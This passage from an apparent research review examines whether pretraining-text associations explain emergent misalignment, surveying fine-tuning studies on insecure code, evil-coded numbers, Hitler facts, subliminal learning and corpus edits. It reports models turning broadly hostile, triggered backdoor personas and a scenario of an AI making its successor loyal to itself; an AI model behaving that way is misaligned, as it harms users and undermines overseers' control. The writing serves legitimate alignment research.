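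Later work weakens the fit. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 trained on the class version showed significant misalignment when test prompts contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. If the examples were evidence of a helpful teacher, we would not expect a mention of education to bring out harmful answers. Nadaf's Qwen model was also no less misaligned after training on the class version than after training on the original.

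### Numbers with a reputation

In another of Betley and colleagues' datasets, the user asks the assistant to continue a number sequence. The researchers generated the answers using a model with the system prompt instruction to be "evil and misaligned", then removed that instruction. The sequences often contain numbers with bad connotations, such as 666 and 911.

The link here is easy to name in advance. A corpus search could count how often "666" appears near "Satan", although "911" would need more care because it is also an emergency number and a Porsche model. Versions of GPT-4o trained on these sequences became misaligned, and the effect was strongest when the test questions had instructions before and after them that resembled the training prompts. Training on numbers that GPT-4o generated with no system prompt, or with one asking it to be helpful, caused almost no misalignment on any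 version of the questions.

The result is in the predicted direction, but a simple association with evil doesn't explain why the format of the question matters so much. It is also unclear whether the notorious numbers cause the effect. A model told to be evil may choose ordinary numbers slightly differently too, and a student model can learn from such differences, as the subliminal learning experiments described below show. A cleaner test would remove every notorious number and train on the rest.

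### Bird names and biographical facts

The result with archaic bird names, from Truthful AI's 2025 paper *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, is probably the best case for the association hypothesis. The names appear mostly in old books, alongside other signs of the period, so when a model is trained to use them, they are good evidence that it should continue a 19th-century text. Few people today use these names except when quoting, whereas insecure code has many harmless sources. Searching for the names in dated documents would probably have been enough to predict the direction of the change.

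The same paper describes a dataset of facts from Hitler's biography, such as a love of Wagner. Each fact is harmless and true of many people, but a model fine-tuned on all of them takes on Hitler's persona and becomes broadly misaligned. A table of trait pairs would predict this poorly, because liking Wagner is at most weakly associated with hostility. The latent-source model predicts it much better. If each fact is only twice as likely to describe Hitler as someone else, 30 independent facts multiply the odds of Hitler by about a billion. Treating the facts as roughly independent is more reasonable here than it was for thousands of similar coding examples, because the facts come from different parts of one life.

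*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* put such facts into the prompts of GPT-4.1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It describes the effect as the model choosing one persona that accounts for many answers over a separate exception for each. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 90 to 102 of these facts to snapshots of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. When asked for its name, the model answered "Hitler" about 90% of the time in every snapshot from 2 trillion tokens onwards. Its accuracy on further facts, such as the name of its doctor, was much less stable, swinging between 20% and 95% from one snapshot to the next.

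In a third experiment from the 2025 paper, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. Plot summaries link 1984 with the murderous version, so the result again fits associations in web text, even though the training examples had taught the opposite goals.

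These links are strong and specific. The researchers built the Hitler dataset from his biography, so they must have had that link in mind before training, and they had reason to think a model would know the links they chose. The results show that strong associations can guide generalisation, but they give little reason to think that a weak and disputed one, such as the link between insecure code and hatred, can too.

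### Bad taste, excrement and swearing

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff identified a link between unpopular tastes and misalignment before testing it by fine-tuning, but drew it from the answers of misaligned models rather than from web text. When asked about art, music and atmosphere, models trained on medical disinformation, lies or cheating at tasks all tended to prefer things that most people dislike. Woodruff then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that express unpopular preferences but contain no harmful content. On average, 15.9% of its answers to the usual misalignment questions were misaligned. Popular preferences, stated in the same contexts and equally strongly, caused notably less misalignment, and the results held in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

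This forecast was successful in the ordinary sense, and it fits the symmetry of lift, since the link held in both directions. But it shows only that the models associate bad taste with malice. A corpus count might not show the same association, because most people who love accordion music are presumably harmless. One commenter on Woodruff's post suggested that the model might infer a provocative speaker, such as someone who names a mocked band to get a reaction, and proposed training on preferences that the speaker admits with embarrassment. Woodruff had already found that mild preferences with long explanations also caused misalignment, which is some evidence against the idea that the speaker has to sound provocative.

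The scatological case is a weaker result and a weaker prediction. Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned the small model GPT-4.1 nano on 200 correct but scatological answers. In one example, the assistant is asked what someone might find on a pavement and answers "Dog poo". The fine-tuned model gave some harmful answers to the standard questions, such as saying it wanted to hack into government systems. These answers were rare, but more common than after fine-tuning on normal answers to the same training questions.

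Bostock later suggested that the examples might violate a human norm against bringing up excrement at random, but called this explanation "unbelievably vague". One reader proposed that harmless assistants might be rare in pretraining text, so that fine-tuning easily erases their behaviour. Another thought the model had learned the behaviour of such assistants so well that it classified these answers as coming from something else. The second reader found it arguably concerning that opposite premises could both seem to explain the result.

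The comparison with normal answers is also flawed, because the scatological training had to change the model more, whatever its content. At the start of training, the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the training text lower probability, was about 6 nats for the scatological answers and 3 for the normal ones, corresponding to typical token probabilities of about 0.25% and 5%.

A follow-up, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), reworded the answers in the language of non-dual spirituality, so that droppings in a forest became "one nature expressing itself". The loss started even higher, at about 7 nats, but the training caused less misalignment, so the original effect evidently required more than improbable text about excrement. Perhaps only the crude answers suggest a mischievous speaker. That would fit a latent-source model, but this explanation is also post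 hoc.

Fine-tuning on profanity fits web associations better than fine-tuning on insecure code does. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that a model trained on profanity became less polite, mostly in harmless ways. Even its harmful answers sounded more like a rude person than a cartoon villain. This is much what we would expect from web text, where people who swear a lot are often rude but rarely want to enslave humanity. The insecure code result is harder to explain this way, because programmers who write insecure code don't usually want that either.

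### Traits carried by unrelated numbers

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to it. In a typical experiment, researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves owls and ask it to continue number sequences. They filter the answers, then fine-tune a student model on the numbers. The student becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

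van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated this design with 10,000 sequences for each trait. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as both teacher and student, numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him from about 0.06% to 78%. The control student had learned from numbers produced without any such instruction. The effect was not universal. Numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers made the Qwen student less likely to name those animals, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait.

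The association hypothesis would not have predicted this result, because the numbers have no obvious connection with owls or politicians. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 where guessing gives 0.5. But a difference too faint to detect in one sequence could still add up over 10,000 sequences, so we can't yet rule out that web text very slightly links particular numbers with particular animals.

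The people who discovered subliminal learning offered an explanation that needs no such link. If teacher and student start with the same parameters, training the student to imitate the teacher on almost anything also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much a shared start matters by varying what teacher and student had in common. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters and OLMo models with about 1 billion. The gains below are percentage-point increases in the probability of naming the target animal. They overstate the typical effect because they cover only students that exceeded every control.

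| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia:** same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo:** same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
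| Different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |

The Pythia models all learned from the same text, so any faint links it contains between numbers and animals were available to all of them. Yet the median gain drops from 35.3 points to 1.9 or less when the starting weights differ. Corpus associations can therefore explain at most a small part of the effect in these models. In the OLMo models, changing the corpus made little difference once the starting weights also differed. Some transfer remains after every change, so shared starting weights are not strictly necessary.

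Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. A student can evidently learn a preference just from which numbers are common, although the table suggests that the link between numbers and preferences is mostly particular to one model.

Ordinary associations still affect the student's preferences. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 cities, animals or colours to favour, then measured the student's preference for all 30. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In all 30 combinations of model, data and trait type, transfer between different traits was stronger within groups the researchers had defined, such as shades of one colour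 or cities in one region.

In 75.3% of the tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait still came first about 25% of the time, compared with the 3% or so expected among 30 traits if the numbers carried no information about it. Web text could well explain why green rises with emerald, but it doesn't explain how the numbers came to carry information about emerald.

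### Similar text, different models

Most large language models are trained on broadly similar web text, so we might expect the same fine-tuning data to affect them similarly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and secure code, with two random seeds each. They then scored the models' completions of 240 sentences, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust, for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one.

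Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B met this standard with both seeds. Three other models met it with one seed, and seven never did. Across these 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67. This figure is uncertain because it covers only 13 models, a few of them far larger than the rest, and GPT-4o's size is an estimate.

One possible defence of the association hypothesis is that a model must recognise a security flaw before it can treat the flaw as evidence about the author, and larger models are probably better at recognising flaws. This is plausible because smaller models do become misaligned when the fault is easier to see. For example, all four models that Vetter and colleagues trained on bad advice became misaligned, and none had more than 27 billion parameters. But if this defence is right, a forecast needs to include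 how well the model recognises the trait as well as corpus counts.

Other differences are harder to explain by web associations. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version share their main pretraining, but training on insecure code lowered the assistant's score by 3.06 and 4.42 points more than secure code did, depending on the seed, and the base version's by only 1.34 and 2.29. For Llama-3.1-70B, changing only the seed changed the gap between insecure and secure code from a non-significant 0.99 points to a significant 2.06.

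The null model is compatible with some differences between language models, because *k*, the effective number of examples, can vary between them. A language model that barely changes after fine-tuning therefore doesn't refute it. But changing *k* cannot reverse the direction of an effect. Mukherjee and colleagues and Hunter and colleagues found that models agree fairly well on which traits or subjects affect each other.

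Wen and colleagues found such reversals within a single pretraining run. The same insecure-code fine-tuning made some successive snapshots of Olmo 3 more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely. The pretraining text was in random order, so neighbouring snapshots must have been trained on nearly the same associations. But if the average effect is close to zero, noise could easily change its sign, even after averaging over four seeds. The reversals would be stronger evidence in a model that insecure code reliably makes misaligned.

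The dependence on size may also be specific to insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published in November, introduced a benchmark called EMERGE and used it to test eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets. For each behaviour *b*, they measured how much of the possible increase in misalignment had occurred:

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(\text{after})-r_b(\text{before})}{1-r_b(\text{before})}$$

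where *r<sub>b</sub>* is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If discrimination rises from 30% to 44% of answers, for example, the shift is 0.14/0.70 = 0.2. These are the average shifts over all datasets and behaviours, together with the change in scores on ordinary ability tests:

| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Average shift | Change in ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
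| Ministral-3 (14) | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3 (12) | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3 (4) | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4 (31) | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 (27) | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The rank correlation between model size and average shift is about −0.12, so size barely predicts the shift here. This doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because their two consistent cases were both above 200 billion parameters and the largest model in the table has 70 billion. Some of Ministral's large shift may reflect lost ability rather than malice. Qwen3.8 may have barely shifted because the fine-tuning method left an important part of its unusual architecture unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. Still, a 14-billion-parameter model changed far more than a 32-billion-parameter one on the same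 data, and differences in web text are unlikely to be the main reason.

### What counts as transfer?

The choice of test also affects whether a dataset counts as a success for the association hypothesis. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the usual eight questions, but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. From the eight questions alone, we would conclude that nothing had spread. Schreiber and Goldstein tested for bias but averaged it with seven other categories, which could hide a change in any one category.

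The web-text explanation relies on associations from hateful message boards, so its most natural prediction is a rise in discrimination. However, the benchmark scores discrimination by comparing answers with a reference, so ordinary mistakes could account for some of the rise. The explanation would also have to fit the other behaviours, because training on insecure code should not raise discrimination more than it raises behaviours that appear more often with insecure code in the corpus.

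Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, the misalignment rate on the eight questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift, so it is a reasonable guide to the overall amount of change. But it is a poor guide to which behaviours changed, because even among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the behaviour that differed most typically differed by 0.28. A null model that predicts a single rate for "misalignment" could therefore be right about the rate and wrong about much of the model's behaviour.

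Different judges can also give substantially different rates for the same answers. Domingues and colleagues calculated each shift separately with two judges from different families, then averaged the results. Rates also depend on what content counts as emergent misalignment. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, did not count a model trained on bad financial advice as emergently misaligned if it only gave poor medical advice. Under their stricter rules, the finance dataset and a fiction dataset caused only traces of emergent misalignment, on certain types of question. The null model still has to predict the transfer from bad financial advice to bad medical advice, but that transfer is much less surprising under the model than praise for Nazis.

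The wording of the test prompt can matter more than any of this. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt told the model to fill in a code template and answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the training mixture. The association hypothesis would therefore seem to fail if tested with the standard questions but succeed if tested with the code template.

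Another of their datasets shows how fine-tuning can create a new association. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. Web text may explain why a model trained on poisonous recipes would be malicious in other ways too. It is very unlikely to explain why the misaligned answers appear only when the prompt involves fishing or the sea, because the model could learn that link from the recipes.

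## Do other explanations predict the same transfer?

A result that fits the associations in web text supports them as the explanation only if other explanations predict something different. The two main alternatives are that a model becomes harmful in general more easily than it becomes harmful about one subject, and that fine-tuning weakens the effects of the safety training that made the assistant harmless. Neither depends on how often insecure code and hostile talk appear together.

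### Is general misalignment easier to learn?

A model trained on bad medical advice can fit its examples by giving bad advice about everything or only about medicine. Since all the examples are medical, they don't favour either solution. In a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Soligo and colleagues investigated why models tend to learn the general one. To get the narrow one, they added a penalty for changes outside the domain:

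$$L = L_{\text{advice}} + \lambda D_{\text{outside}}$$

*L*<sub>advice</sub> is the usual training loss on the bad advice, *D*<sub>outside</sub> measures how far the model's predictions on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Training with this penalty produced a narrowly misaligned model, so the narrow solution exists even though ordinary training doesn't produce it.

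The general solution achieved a lower loss than a narrow one of the same size, and small disturbances did less damage to it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes the general solution as more stable and as involving a smaller parameter change. It adds that the narrow solution is fragile, because a little further training without the penalty makes the misalignment general.

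A toy example shows how a smaller change can be the more general one. Suppose two signals inside a model can make an answer more harmful. The first has a strength of 1 on every prompt, and the second has a strength of 0.5 on medical prompts and 0 on others. To raise the harmfulness of medical answers by 2 points, we could give the first signal a weight of 2 or the second a weight of 4. The smallest change that works uses both, with weights of 1.6 and 0.8. It also raises harmfulness on every other subject by 1.6 points, 80% of the rise in medicine, although no training example came from those subjects.

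In a real model, the strength of such signals would come largely from pretraining, so web text could also be the reason the general solution is easy. Soligo and colleagues have some evidence for this. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), they found the general solution "more influential in the pre-training distribution", meaning that it matters more for predicting ordinary pretraining text. This makes sense because a model of web text often needs to recognise a malicious speaker, but rarely one who is malicious only about medicine.

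But a direction could influence predictions just because malice is common in the corpus, which is closer to a marginal frequency than to co-occurrence. The measurement therefore connects ease of learning with pretraining text, but it doesn't show whether malice co-occurs with bad medical advice or insecure code in that text.

### How hard is it to keep misalignment narrow?

Changing the learning-rate schedule does not seem to be enough to prevent the transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained one Qwen model on a dataset of risky financial advice using 29 schedules, which vary the size of the training updates over time. Among runs that fitted the training data equally well, none was clearly better aligned than the others. This supports the idea that models learn the general solution by default, though only for one model and one dataset.

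A small amount of harmless data works much better. Kaczér and colleagues had several misaligned models and the original model read harmless answers, and looked for answers that the misaligned models found much less probable. They added the best of these to harmful fine-tuning data, in an amount equal to 5% of it. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the misalignment rates were as follows:

| Subject of harmful data | General questions, harmful data only | General questions, with 5% added | Same subject, harmful data only | Same subject, with 5% added |
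|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Law | 25.3% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 18.2% |

The model remained about as harmful on the subject it was trained on, but nearly all of the wider misalignment disappeared. The general solution is evidently easy to learn only while nothing in the training data contradicts it. Associations in web text could also explain this result, since the added answers are evidence that the speaker isn't malicious.

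Each figure comes from a single run, and other studies disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents the spread. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. A model that appears narrowly misaligned may also have broader misalignment that the test prompts don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues found this when they trained on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations and then tested with prompts that resembled the code.

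The timing of misalignment is harder to explain. If the general solution is easier, misalignment should appear early in fine-tuning. But in the runs where insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before their alignment became significantly worse. With reckless medical advice, models had learned only about 39% of the task when misalignment appeared. The ease account therefore fits medical advice better than insecure code, which prompted the original surprise. A general change might still begin early in both cases but take longer to show in answers unrelated to code.

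### Does fine-tuning wear away safety training?

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that the hostility is old behaviour returning. The study compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. One test measured the probability each version gave to an answer in which the model wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The probability was low for the assistant, and higher and very similar for the base and fine-tuned models.

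Giordani also compared the models' internal activity on insecure code. Subtracting the base model's average activity from the assistant's gives the direction in which assistant training had moved the model. Along this direction, the fine-tuned model stayed close to the assistant in early layers but moved back towards the base model in later ones. In a similar comparison on toxic text, one of the main changes from assistant training closely resembled one of the main changes on insecure code. If a single mechanism restrains both insecure code and toxic text, weakening it by fine-tuning on insecure code could also make the model more hostile.

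The main weakness is the lack of a fourth model, fine-tuned on secure code. Fine-tuning on secure code causes almost no misalignment in this Qwen assistant. If it also moves the internal activity back towards the base model, that movement cannot explain why a model becomes hostile. The direction also includes everything else that changed during assistant training, such as conversational style.

Giordani also calculated the parameter changes that individual examples would cause, using the insecure code dataset and the version in which the user asks for insecure code for teaching. Changes from the same dataset tended to point in similar directions, while those from different datasets were often unrelated or opposed. This contrast is less striking than it looks because Giordani first subtracted an average from the changes, which can make similar changes look opposed. If one dataset pushes a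 parameter up by 10 and the other pushes it up by 8, subtracting their average of 9 leaves +1 and −1. Giordani acknowledges that this analysis alone does not prove that fine-tuning erodes alignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more after training on insecure code, which fits the erosion explanation. The correlation was −0.60 and remained after controlling for model size. They caution that the better-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

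### The evidence from base models

A base model has had no safety training for fine-tuning to weaken. Yet the base Qwen model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned gave far more misaligned answers after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Their web-application template made hostility hard to distinguish from insecure code, so they raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that the remaining answers usually contained something misaligned besides the code.

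Schreiber and Goldstein's sentence-completion test avoids the template. They found three models misaligned with only one seed, and two of these, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-30B, were base models. This modestly supports the Qwen result.

Other evidence counts against erosion as the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that misalignment was stronger in "helpful-only" models, which have not had the usual safety training, than in models that have. As we saw, training models to comply with harmful requests did not make them broadly hostile, and the scores that Zhang and colleagues measured after fine-tuning only weakly resembled the base model's.

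Misalignment is also easy to reverse. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers to one kind of task in medicine, finance or sport, which made them misaligned. They then fine-tuned each model on harmless answers to one kind of task in one subject. In most cases, this brought misalignment on a broad set of questions close to zero, even when the subject or task differed from that of the harmful answers. The harmful fine-tuning more plausibly suppressed the models' safety training than destroyed it, because a few thousand harmless financial summaries could hardly have rebuilt it.

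A weaker version of the erosion account is still plausible. Assistant training may suppress tendencies from pretraining, and fine-tuning may weaken that suppression while also strengthening malice directly. A defender could add that recent base models were trained on web text that includes many conversations with assistants, so they may already have some assistant-like restraint to lose.

### Where the predictions differ

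The three accounts make different predictions in three cases:

| Case | Web associations | Easier general solution | Erosion of safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two traits that never appear together in the corpus | No transfer, unless a third topic links them | Transfer if one small change produces both | Transfer if the same safety training restrains both |
| A harmless narrow dataset | Hostility only if web text links the content with hostility | A broad change, but hostile only if that is the easiest way to fit the data | Some misalignment whenever training disturbs the restraint |
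| A base model | Transfer | Transfer | No transfer beyond the base model's usual behaviour |

The base model results therefore count against strict erosion but don't help us choose between the other two accounts.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also gives little evidence that erosion is the main cause. When Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on good answers about law, medicine or security, its misalignment rate was between 0% and 0.33%, compared with 0.08% before fine-tuning. Secure code raised it to 1.34%, about a third of the rate for insecure code. Erosion might explain part of the small effect of insecure code in this model, but almost none of the much larger effect of bad advice. It also doesn't explain why, in Woodruff's experiments, fine-tuning on unpopular preferences about art and music caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on popular ones.

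Harmless data can do more damage to refusals. Reddy and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers chose 100 harmless examples whose effect on the model's parameters resembled that of harmful ones. After the model was trained on them, more than 70% of attempts to get it to comply with harmful requests succeeded, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. But Domingues and colleagues treat weakened refusals as a separate failure from emergent misalignment.

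The first case would be the best test of web associations, but it is hard to find two traits in real web text that have no link, even an indirect one. Askin and colleagues avoided this by training small networks from scratch on artificial data. Each prompt contains a task label and a sequence of abstract steps. Every task has two valid answers, such as the final step or the opening step. In pretraining, 40% of examples used the first type of answer and 60% used the second. The type appears to have been chosen separately for each example, so giving the second type in one task was no evidence of giving it in another, and the lift between them was about 1.

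As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers next trained the network to give the first type of answer in every task. They then trained it for ten steps on the second type, using one task in one of five domains. The second type became 84 to 93 percentage points more common for that task in all five domains. Its share also rose by 59 to 78 points in another task, by 28 to 39 points in a third, and hardly at all in a fourth.

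Direct associations from pretraining would not have predicted any transfer between tasks. A simple return to pretraining behaviour doesn't fit either, because it should bring the second type back to about 60% in every task. The ease account fits better, because the model selects its answer in the most affected task in much the same way as in the trained task, and one small change could alter both.

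However, the middle stage may explain the spread. It taught the network to give the first type of answer everywhere, which may have linked the tasks through a single switch. Repeating the experiment without that stage would show whether the second type still spreads. The answers also have no moral content, so even a clear result might not apply to malice.

### Can the accounts be combined?

Many measurements fit all three accounts. Reddy and colleagues took models already misaligned by insecure code and compared the parameter changes that further training on different examples would cause. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's change was more similar to a harmful answer's in 60% of pairs for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model. Shared associations, an easy general solution and a weakened restraint could each produce this similarity. Domingues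 and colleagues point out that the explanations also come from studies with different models, data and training methods, which makes them hard to test against each other.

The accounts may also describe different parts of one process. The ease account explains why a model generalises, but not why training on profanity makes it rude while training on insecure code makes it murderous. Web associations could explain this difference by determining which kinds of character a model has learned and which of them fit the examples. Fine-tuning then determines whether the model adopts such a character outside the narrow task, and earlier safety training affects how readily it does so.

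The strength of training matters. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate. It kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task but lost 76.5% of the misalignment. In the latent-source model, gentler training would reduce *k*, the effective number of examples.

As with the adjustable discount, we could use this combination to explain away any single failure by saying that the training was too gentle. The better test is again to rank many pairs of traits by how much transfer they show. Gentler training should leave that ranking roughly unchanged, and the ranking should match the associations in the corpus. If transfer instead followed the size of the parameter change each pair requires, and corpus associations did not improve the forecast, the ease account would be enough to explain the transfer.

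## Does changing the pretraining corpus change the transfer?

Even if corpus associations ranked the pairs of traits correctly, they might not cause the transfer. Traits with related meanings tend to appear together in text, and a model may also represent them similarly for other reasons. Sarcasm and cruelty, for example, might often appear on the same page and might also depend on the same internal signal for contempt. The lift would then predict the transfer without causing it. To test whether the associations cause the transfer, researchers have to change how the traits appear in the corpus, train a model on the new version, and check whether the transfer changes.

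### Editing part of a corpus

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a general method for testing how changes to the pretraining corpus affect a model. They took an early snapshot of an OLMo 2 model, edited the next batch of training documents, and repeated that stretch of pretraining with the same settings. If the model then behaves differently from a copy trained on the unedited batch, the edit caused the difference, though it may also have changed properties other than the intended one that contributed to it.

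In one experiment, researchers chose facts the model had just learned and replaced every document in the preceding batch that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer stopped the learning completely, though this meant replacing 17 to 44% of the batch instead of 0.5 to 5%. When they moved documents that mentioned both into an earlier batch, the model learned more of the facts early. Co-occurrence therefore causes some of the learning, but earlier batches or indirect links probably also contribute.

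In another experiment, on gender stereotypes, the researchers changed "he" to "she" in documents that mention a mostly male profession, and made the opposite change for mostly female professions. The models then showed less bias when deciding which of two professions a pronoun referred to. This edit comes close to varying an association by itself, because it changes the pronouns around each profession but not how often the profession appears. However, it also changes the total number of each pronoun. The test measured the same association that the researchers had edited, and they didn't fine-tune the model on one trait to see whether another would follow.

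### More or less text about misaligned AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) combined a changed corpus with narrow fine-tuning. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents. One corpus was unfiltered. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, and replaced 9.3% of the web documents. The other two were unfiltered but had about 1% synthetic text added, which depicts AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations in one corpus and behaving well in similar situations in the other.

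The researchers then gave each base model questions in which an AI assistant has to choose between two actions. In one, it is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Corpus | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
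| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The differences partly survived assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the covered questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra text about aligned AI. Oddly, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Still, the results are good evidence that pretraining text can lastingly change how a model behaves as an assistant.

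Changing the pretraining corpus did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Each dataset made every model misaligned, as measured by the eight questions from the insecure-code experiment. The rates varied, but no corpus gave consistently lower rates than the others. After training on financial advice, even the model whose corpus included extra text about aligned AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

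This is hard to reconcile with the simplest latent-source model, in which the same fine-tuning should add about the same amount to each language model's log-odds and so preserve the original gap. Before the narrow fine-tuning, the two models' rates of misaligned choices were 34% and 9%, so the first model's odds were about five times the second's. If fine-tuning raised the first model's rate on those questions to 70%, the second's should reach only about 31%. We would expect some trace of that gap on the other questions too. The latent-source model could still be right if the fine-tuning was strong enough to push all four language models to the same plateau. It could also be right if deception and power-seeking, the topics of the synthetic documents, are only loosely related to giving reckless advice, as they may be.

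The result is much weaker evidence against a null model based on pairs of traits. The four corpora differ in how much they contain about AI, but probably very little in how often bad medical advice appears alongside hostility. This null model would therefore predict roughly the same transfer from all four, which is what happened. The other explanations of emergent misalignment don't clearly predict a difference either, so the experiment doesn't help us choose between them. The researchers also trained only one model on each corpus, so small differences between the models may be noise.

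### A corpus made of artificial tasks

Researchers know exactly what an artificial corpus contains. Askin and colleagues use artificial tasks in which the first type of answer stands for aligned behaviour and the second for misaligned behaviour. For a separate experiment, they built a larger artificial world with 96 combinations of eight domains and twelve tasks, and trained versions of GPT-2 small on it from scratch.

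A domain in this world is a set of 16 abstract steps, with rules about which step can follow which. Each prompt is a path of three to six steps through a domain. The network receives each step only as one of several short strings of tokens that can express it. The task determines which steps belong in the answer. In the easiest task, the first type of answer is the last step of the path and the second type is the first step. In the hardest, the network has to list all the steps that belong to one of two hidden sets.

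The researchers pretrained four networks in which the second type made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples. As before, they then trained each network to give the first type everywhere and fine-tuned it briefly on the second type, using one task in one domain. They measured how often each network gave the second type in the other 95 combinations of task and domain.

After fine-tuning on the easiest task, the rate outside the fine-tuned combination was 15 to 18% in all four networks. After fine-tuning on the hardest task, it rose from about 7% in the network with the lowest share to about 15% in the one with the highest. The outside rate was 20% of the rate within the combination at the lowest share and 37% at the highest, which implies that the rate within the combination rose only from about 35% to about 41%.

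These rates were measured after fine-tuning, so they include any second-type answers the network was already giving. A network that saw only the second type in pretraining might have kept giving more of those answers. But both fine-tuning experiments started from the same four networks, so leftover answers should have raised the rate for the easiest task as well. They could explain the result only if true transfer from the easiest task happened to fall by a similar amount. Having only one network for each share is a more serious limitation.

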